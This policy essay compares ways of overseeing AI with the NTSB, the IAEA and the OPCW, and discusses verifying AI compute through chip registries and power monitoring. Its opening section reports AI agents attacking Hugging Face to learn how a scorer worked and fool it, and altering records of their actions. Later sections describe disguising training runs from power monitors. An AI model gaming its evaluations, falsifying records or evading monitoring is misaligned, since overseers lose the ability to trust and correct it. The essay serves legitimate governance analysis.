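Certification before release would probably not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A reporting deadline might not have helped much either, since OpenAI announced the problem within a day of discovering it. The harmful delay came before that discovery, when OpenAI missed or did not act on several signs described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

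The proposed reporting rules might not even have covered the incident. OpenAI's June plan applies to deployed models. Anthropic's definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and the agents did alter records of their actions. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a company's lawyers could dispute. Moran's bill is clearer because its list includes any attempt by a model to evade human oversight.

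OpenAI chose the outside investigators. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its own findings, and asked two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI arranged conversations with its staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning.

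This access was valuable, and METR called it an excellent precedent, but it was far less than METR had recommended in July, when it said a thorough investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for its causes. The three researchers had so much material and so little time that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered the agents' judgement "significantly worse" than human researchers'.

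OpenAI also limited the period under review. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that the company asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. The version of the report on Redwood's website lists the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues say they concentrated on the later week. The events leading up to the attack had begun in May, and an NTSB investigator would have wanted to start with them. Because the review started later, OpenAI itself wrote most of the account of how it missed the early signs.

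OpenAI's 37-page report and the outside researchers' 91-page report both came out on 26 August. OpenAI could ask for redactions to the researchers' report, but Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they said otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas most press accounts said the agents were stealing answers to a test. OpenAI admitted in its report that it could have responded to some early signals sooner, but Forlini noted that the report left out the instructions OpenAI staff had given the agents.

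The outside report was informative, and there is no sign that OpenAI dictated its conclusions. But it depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and a company with more to hide could have refused outsiders access. In an op-ed that Common Dreams described, Arnold and Llerena called for a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR.

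OpenAI's next arrangement was not much more independent. In November, it announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its internal models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can interview and must approve the models, documents and researchers that Transluce can use. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but these limits come from the announcements themselves.)

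Under the NTSB's system, OpenAI would still have supplied the transcripts and the engineers to explain them, because nobody else understood its test environment. But the board would have decided which weeks to examine, whom to interview and when it had enough evidence. Congress could create such a board for AI without first working out how to certify a model, and METR and Redwood could lend it experts while it recruited its own.

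## How does the IAEA work, and how well has it worked?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Altman's preferred model, works in countries that can turn its inspectors away, whereas American law lets the FAA ground an aircraft and the NTSB subpoena a company's records. The IAEA has caught some governments hiding nuclear work and missed others, and it has always depended on other countries to act on its findings.

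### What the agency inspects

National regulators, such as the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission, license nuclear reactors and can shut them down. The IAEA publishes safety standards, but they are mostly advice that a country can ignore, and its safety teams visit only at a government's invitation. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, gives the agency some credit for the absence of another accident on the scale of Chernobyl. That seems generous, because national regulators and plant operators do most to keep reactors safe. And the 2011 Fukushima disaster received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, though it released much less radioactive material.

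Under nuclear safeguards, the agency's inspections are compulsory. Inspectors check only that a country has not diverted uranium or plutonium to weapons, so a badly run reactor can pass if all its fuel is accounted for.

The IAEA opened in 1957. Most of its inspection work came from the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and agreed to inspections. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises open only some of their civilian sites to inspectors. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 locations.

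The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, fewer than 300 of them inspectors, and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. More than a third of the budget pays for safeguards. Governments contribute on a scale based largely on national income, so none can choose a more lenient inspectorate. But a country can reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones.

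### How inspectors track nuclear material

A country first declares its nuclear material and the design of each facility that holds it. It must send preliminary plans for a new facility as soon as it decides to build one, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary. Inspectors compare the building with the plans because an undeclared pipe could carry material past the measuring points.

The operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does with cash. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships out 900 kg. It should have 300 kg left. If it has only 292 kg, the other 8 kg is "material unaccounted for". Someone may have stolen it, or it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong. Measurement error is a serious problem at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could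 be off by 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs, without any theft.

Inspectors visit to check the accounts against the material itself. They can't measure everything, so they sample. If a store holds 100 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each, a government that wanted 8 kg might empty eight of them. An inspector who opened 20 at random would have about an 84% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. The government might instead take 80 g from every container, which inspectors would miss with a quick look but find by weighing carefully. It could also put dummy fuel in the reactor or borrow material from another site during the inspection, as the glossary describes.

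Inspectors use seals and cameras to keep track of nuclear material between visits. A broken seal means somebody may have opened the container, but if the seal is intact, inspectors need not measure the contents again. The agency calls an unbroken record of the material "continuity of knowledge". If that record is lost, inspectors have to find and measure the material again.

Accounts and cameras do little to detect material that a country never declared, but environmental sampling can help. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for uranium or plutonium particles too small to see. A single uranium particle can show how far someone enriched it, meaning how much they raised its share of uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction.

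But inspectors need access to take a sample. Under the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement the IAEA introduced in 1997, a country declares more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and some equipment manufacturing. Inspectors can also visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. A proposed American nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia would allow inspections at two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

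This gap affects what the agency can conclude. In 2024, 137 states had an Additional Protocol in force, and the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025). For another 92 states, with or without the protocol, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use. It drew no conclusion for 15 states, which had outdated agreements meant for countries with very little nuclear material, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

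If ordinary access is not enough, the agency can request a special inspection of other places. It has done so against a government's wishes only once, in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused.

The inspectors don't decide what happens to a country that breaks the rules. They report to the agency's director general, who reports to a Board of Governors of 35 countries. If the board finds that a country has not complied, the IAEA's statute requires the board to tell the United Nations Security Council, though it can delay. The council can order sanctions or authorise force, but only with nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) describes this procedure.

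### How much material, and how quickly

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one nuclear bomb. That amount is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). These figures allow for some waste in manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

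Inspectors also need to find a diversion before the country can turn the material into a weapon. The agency estimates how long it would take to make the metal parts of a bomb and bases its inspection schedule partly on that estimate.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
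| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals look too slow for the most dangerous materials. A country could make bomb parts from plutonium metal in ten days, yet inspectors could meet their goal even if they noticed three weeks after that. The ten-day estimate assumes the country has already built and tested everything else it needs, and it leaves out the time to assemble the bomb. Even so, there could be very little warning. The agency's advisers proposed these goals as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

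### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq was the IAEA's worst failure. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors were there to check declared material and did not look in those buildings.

The agency discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. They found and dismantled most of it within a few years. Its failure to find the programme earlier led the agency to adopt environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol, and to check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as accurate.

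The agency did much better in Iraq the second time, but its finding did not prevent the invasion. In March 2003, it told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. An American-led coalition invaded less than two weeks later, and the coalition's own searches later confirmed that the agency was right.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s without inspectors detecting them. It had not joined the NPT and kept its enrichment plant outside safeguards, so it was not breaking any rules the IAEA was there to enforce. It dismantled the bombs before joining the treaty in 1991, and revealed their existence in 1993. IAEA inspectors used old operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant had produced, compared this with the declared stock and found no sign that any was missing. South Africa did not have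 to be forced to comply, because its government wanted the world to believe it had disarmed.

### North Korea and Syria

North Korea let inspectors in under a full safeguards agreement in 1992. It told them it had separated about 90 g of plutonium from reactor fuel, all in 1990. But samples suggested it had done so on several occasions, and American satellite images showed what looked like hidden waste stores. The IAEA asked for a special inspection, and after North Korea refused, its board reported the country to the Security Council in April 1993.

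This was a clear success for the inspectors, who found the problem within a year. The council urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze plutonium production for eight years, with IAEA inspectors monitoring the freeze. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and, in 2006, tested its first bomb. Sanctions followed, but North Korea kept its weapons.

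North Korea has not allowed the IAEA into the country since 2009, according to *UN Nuclear Watchdog Voices "Serious Concern" As North Korea Expands Uranium Enrichment* (Birchall, 2026). The agency still follows some of the country's nuclear work from outside. In November 2026, its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that North Korea had finished the exterior of an extension to its Yongbyon enrichment plant the month before.

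In Syria, the agency failed to detect a probable reactor before it was destroyed. Israel bombed the building, at Dair Alzour, in September 2007, and the IAEA did not learn that it might have been a reactor until the United States shared intelligence the following April. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the site, and found uranium particles that Syria could not convincingly explain. Syria refused further access. In 2011, the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and its board referred Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

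The agency never requested a special inspection in Syria, perhaps because another refusal would have made it look weak. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors visit related sites, some 18 years after the bombing (UN News, *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests*, 2025).

### Iran

An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak in 2002. Inspectors then pieced together much of the programme's history. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the council imposed several rounds of sanctions. These helped bring about a deal in 2015 under which Iran limited its enrichment and accepted much closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. This was probably the closest the system has come to working as its designers intended. President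 Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran later broke the deal's limits, enriching some uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% normally used in weapons.

Environmental sampling also worked. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran that it visited in 2019 and 2020. Iran never explained them satisfactorily, and on 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found the country in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined soon afterwards. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives this timeline.

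Inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They knew that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), or a little more than ten significant quantities. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reported that the IAEA also said before the war that it had "no indication" of a systematic Iranian programme to build a weapon. Even when inspectors can weigh the uranium, they can't easily tell whether a government has decided to make a bomb. Brundage noted that even the United States and Israel seemed to disagree about whether Iran had.

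The agency no longer knows where Iran's uranium is. Iran let inspectors return to many undamaged sites later in 2025, but not to the bombed ones. A second war began in February 2026. Some hoped inspections would resume after an American-Iranian memorandum in June, but in September inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power plant, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors have never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the 2025 bombing started. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that the plant's exact location is unconfirmed.

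In November 2026, Grossi reported that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted its declared material. This means inspectors can no longer exclude the possibility that Iran is building a bomb, but it doesn't mean that Iran is doing so.

The diplomatic response has been slow. The board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times before voting to do so on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China were among the three against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described council action as unlikely, since either country could veto it. Eight days after the board's vote, they vetoed a one-year extension for the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran. Russia had ended a similar panel on North Korea in 2024, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).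 Iranian state television reported that the Security Council met about Iran in October despite Russian and Chinese objections (PressTV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026)). They could not block the meeting because the veto does not apply to votes on whether to hold one.

On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Iran is still legally bound to accept inspections. But its declared sites were bombed, and some other governments may now worry that disclosing the location of their facilities to inspectors would help an enemy target them.

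### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger inspection powers than the IAEA. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and inspectors can arrive with as little as 12 hours' notice. No member has ever used this power. A government that demanded an inspection would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and its rival might demand an inspection in return.

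Akash Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, compared the two bodies and found that both can establish what happened but have to rely on the Security Council and individual governments to impose serious penalties.

Syria shows how much this matters. It joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. International teams removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but Syria had not declared everything, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. In 2021, the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. Wasil points out that Russia, Syria's ally, obstructed tougher action at the Security Council.

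Russia was an even harder case. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil notes that Russia faced American sanctions but no official OPCW investigation of the alleged violations. Members had voted Russia off the OPCW's executive council in 2023, but they could not take away its veto on the UN Security Council.

Wasil still thinks such bodies are worth having, because governments need reliable information when they negotiate. He also expects compliance to rise and fall with politics, so an agreement may be useful even if it does not last.

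### Facts and time, but no force

The IAEA is most useful as a source of information that rival governments can believe. Its inspectors come from many countries and use published methods, and few governments seriously disputed its figures for Iran's uranium before the war. It is good at tracking material it knows about, but its record on secret sites is mixed. In Iraq, Syria and Iran, it needed a war, foreign intelligence or an opposition group to learn where to look.

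Inspections also give governments time to respond. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Brundage explains that this would leave more time to negotiate if Iran began to cheat. The risk of early detection may also deter some countries from trying to build a bomb, though the IAEA describes this effect in its glossary as "essentially non-quantifiable". President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. Inspections probably helped keep the number down, but so did American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb.

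The agency has never had any force of its own. Its inspectors got the access they needed when a government wanted to prove its honesty, as in South Africa, or when powerful countries backed them, as in Iraq after 1991. But outside force can also end inspection. Until Iran was bombed in June 2025, the IAEA could say how much highly enriched uranium the country had and where it was, but it has not been able to since.

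## Can AI development be inspected as nuclear material is?

IAEA inspectors can track bomb material because they can count and weigh it. A frontier model is software, but training one takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. Under most proposals for an "IAEA for AI", inspectors would therefore track the chips.

### The proposals

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human experts, would probably need "something like an IAEA" one day. An international authority would oversee every project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and limit how widely a developer deployed a model. Smaller projects would be exempt, and each country would still decide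 what an AI may say. Companies could first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them.

Altman returned to the idea in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate on AI, and that such a body would have to respond quickly when circumstances changed. By July, he was proposing a US-led forum that would set standards, assess models, and share AI with countries and companies that followed the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out that the rules would be hard to enforce, because outsiders see little of what happens in the data centres where developers train their models.

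Brundage thinks an IAEA for AI would need access and credibility. With access, inspectors would know where the biggest data centres are and could check that no chips had gone missing and that nobody had carried a model out on a thumb drive. They could also audit the models against safety standards. Credibility would come from expertise, an international staff and a reputation for sticking to the facts. Brundage doesn't expect access and credibility to be enough to prevent a crisis, since the IAEA largely had both in Iran and war still broke out.

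The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP unless the agency's council approved an exemption. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to send the agency its training code first, and the agency could refuse permission or pause the run. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

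Countries would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at a site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If inspectors suspected a hidden site, a majority of the agency's 15-member council could order an inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to let them in. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. As a last resort, the treaty would let members sabotage or bomb data centres.

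Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the same limits on training, but their council would start with only the United States and China. They acknowledge that the limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed ban's threshold.

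### What inspectors could count

Chips are the easiest thing to count, because they have serial numbers and come from few factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants made chips below 14 nanometres, a rough measure of how advanced a chip is.

Finding the chips already in use would be harder. The research group Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It has traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but it could identify the buildings for only 15% of the total, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). The 4.5 million chips without a known owner would fill 450 data centres of 10,000 chips each. An inspectorate that relied on public records would therefore start without knowing who owns many of the chips or where most of them are. Most of the unidentified owners probably have nothing to hide,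 and governments could order them to come forward.

Large data centres are visible in satellite images, mainly because of their cooling equipment. An H100 AI chip draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use up to 7 megawatts (MW) before cooling, and the whole site needs roughly 10 MW. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, counting only buildings that their owners label as data centres. A site with 1,000 chips would need about 1 MW, roughly as much as a large office building, so it would be much easier to hide.

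Inspectors can't count training runs directly, so they have to use the number of chips and what the chips are doing to work out how much training could have taken place.

### How many chips a training run needs

The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. An H100 chip can theoretically perform 990 trillion operations a second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data, so 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴) is more realistic.

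A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size at which Anthropic's proposed rules begin, would take 10,000 chips about 29 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds). With 1,000 chips, it would take about 289 days, so a developer cheating at a small site would have to keep the run secret for most of a year.

But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. If that continued, within a few years a developer would need far fewer chips to train an equally capable model.

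| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same capability | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 29 days | 289 days | 50 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3 days | 32 days | 5.5 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 9 hours | 4 days | 223 days |

After four years, a developer could train the model in less than eight months on 16 H100s, which the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. After just over six years, the run would fall below 10²² FLOP, and the developer would not have to report it. Better chips would shorten these times.

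For decades, the IAEA has treated 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Better bomb designs can save some plutonium, but a chain reaction always needs a minimum amount. If the amount needed fell as fast as the computing power needed for a given AI capability, it would be 0.9 kg after two years and 100 g after four.

The threefold rate is an average, and progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. To handle such jumps, the draft treaty lets the agency's director lower the limits immediately, for 30 days, before the council votes on the change.

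If a model of this size is harmless, it doesn't matter who can train one on 16 chips. But if it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, counting chips would give governments only a few years to prepare before small groups could train one too.

MIRI's proposed treaty would stop the efficiency gains themselves by restricting research into better training methods. The agency could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors also review training on monitored chips for new methods, though this would not catch anyone who used a new method at a secret site. The IAEA has no comparable power over physicists. This is much more intrusive than counting chips, but without it the treaty's limits would have to keep falling as training methods improved.

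### Registering and locating chips

Under the draft treaty, each country would give the agency a register of its larger chip clusters and update it at least every 90 days. Countries would have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. Broken chips would stay on the register until the agency had certified their destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates a chip registry as feasible in the near term, but no international one exists.

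A register alone isn't enough, because chips can be smuggled. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly selling H100s, which the United States bars from export to China, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence that anyone is diverting AI chips.

A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a coded question from a trusted server, which times the reply. The signal has to travel both ways and can't go faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if smugglers extracted the secret key a chip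 uses to sign its answers, another machine could answer for it.

American legislators have proposed requiring such checks for exported chips. The Chip Security Act would require location verification within 180 days and could add protection against tampering within two years, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The act was still a proposal in June 2026, and an amendment on chip security submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would have given the commerce secretary a year to write the final rules.

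### Inspecting data centres

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. American officials already visit some foreign buyers to check on exported goods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a visit to a data centre might work. Inspectors would compare the chips' serial numbers with those the exporter reported to the Commerce Department, then check them against the site's floor plan and shipping records.

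Inspectors could check a sample of a site's chips, as IAEA inspectors do with nuclear material. If 100 of 10,000 chips were missing, inspectors who looked for 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of noticing. But a serial number is easier to fake than a weight of plutonium, because someone can stick a label on a dud. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The case illustrates how people can fake an on-site inspection. Inspectors would probably have to switch on some of the chips and test them.

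### Checking what the chips are doing

A full count of chips doesn't show whether they are training a new model or running a finished one for customers (inference). The two use electricity differently. In training, thousands of chips calculate together and then swap results about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Power use during inference has no such rhythm because requests arrive at random.

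A sensor on a single chip can distinguish training from inference. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), researchers clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software separated training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. When they disguised training as inference in four different ways, an improved detector caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases, even though it had not seen the disguise before. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses similar measurements, also on a single chip, to check an operator's account of its work.

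Putting one meter on a whole building would be cheaper for inspectors. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre's electricity use to test whether such a meter could detect the rhythm of training. In five-minute recordings, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid the training in up to 73% of the recordings. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs.

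In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the computing needed to produce an equally good model by 93–267%. At that rate, the 29-day run in the earlier example would take 56 to 106 days.

These results are promising, but nobody has tested the method on a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues also found that other jobs with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm. The method's false-alarm rate over a day was 0.1%, so an agency that monitored 1,000 sites would have about one false alarm a day. They looked only for training in which all the chips work in step. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying out answers, and much of the time is spent generating text, so it may look more like inference.

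Another option is software that uses the chip's own readings of its activity, as in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). Kimpson and colleagues report that this software identifies training with 98.2% accuracy, but only 43–87% on the hardest cases when the operator disguises them. An operator could also tamper with the chip's readings more easily than with an outside meter.

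The closest equivalent to nuclear accounting would be for the operator to declare every job its chips have run. Inspectors would rerun parts of some declared jobs, chosen at random, to see whether the results matched. They would then add up the declared work and check that too little chip time was left over for a secret training run.

Inspectors would have to account for computing very accurately. If they couldn't account for 1% of a year's computing at a site with 10,000 chips, the missing work would equal 100 chips running all year, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than the draft treaty's limit for a single run. Measurement errors cause the same problem at large plutonium plants. Inspectors would also need to repeat the work in a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets, and no such data centre exists.

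Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting what chips can do instead of trying to detect what they are doing. An operator could wire 128 chips closely together but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still send text to customers, but they couldn't swap results with other groups fast enough to train a large model efficiently.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining several methods so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, though how well these work depends on how many accomplices a cheat has and how loyal they are. Staff interviews are also fairly simple, but accomplices who lie well could pass them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

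| Method | What it could show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Whether declared chips are present | Possible now, if governments allow access |
| Trade records and satellite images | Where large numbers of chips went | Possible now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Hidden sites and false declarations | Possible now, but reliability unclear |
| International chip registry | Who holds each chip | Feasible soon, but does not exist |
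| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Proposed in US legislation |
| Power monitoring | Whether chips are training a model | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
| Repeating declared work | Whether the operator told the truth | Research |
| Tamper-proof monitors on or beside chips | What each chip has done | Research |

### Is AI too intangible to inspect?

Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, for the think tank Chatham House, that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons to be governed the same way. Nuclear weapons need special materials that leave measurable traces, and countries without those materials can't build the weapons. AI is general-purpose software that people can copy. They preferred staged approval of AI products, as the FDA does for drugs, and an international body that would gather evidence as the UN's climate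 panel does.

They also thought there was no hard scientific evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) argues, however, that governments need not agree on the danger first, because evaluations can show whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. An agency could also start small, as the IAEA did when its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

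Afina and Lewis underrate how much physical equipment training requires, but they are right about finished models, because the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are just a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing, whereas stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short.

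Scher and Thiergart would therefore try to keep the weights from leaving the data centre. A slow outside connection would also help. At 10 megabits a second, a data centre could send text to thousands of users at once, but copying a terabyte would take more than nine days, giving security staff time to notice. Neither measure would affect open-weight models, which anyone can already download. Inspecting chips might prevent a country from training a more dangerous model, but it couldn't recall one that had already spread.

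### Small sites and quick changes

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden sites becomes intractable as the size limit falls, because there are more buildings to check and the hidden sites stand out less. The 4.5 million chips without a known owner could fill about 280,000 sites of 16 chips each. Brundage similarly suggests that tracking the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models may be quite feasible, but that tracking the top 100 would be much harder, and the top 1,000 harder still.

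A developer could also try to evade inspection by splitting one training run among many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that this wastes computing power, so the developer would need more chips in total and would struggle to avoid a registry that covered most chips. The registry would be less effective if developers learned to mix different types of chips efficiently, because they could then add older, unregistered ones.

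A banned run could finish before inspectors detect it, even at a site they know about. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of plutonium metal within a month. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, and 100,000 could do it in three. A country that updated its chip register every 90 days, as the draft treaty requires, could start and finish a banned run between updates. The treaty would therefore also have inspectors monitor chip use continuously.

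Other dangerous changes would require no extra chips or electricity, so a power meter would not detect them. Brundage gives the example of a company that switches off a safety feature because it is slowing down an automated research project. He thinks some important changes might take hours, minutes or even seconds, though nobody knows yet. He hopes AI auditors could eventually watch for such changes, but governments would first have to find a way to trust the auditors.

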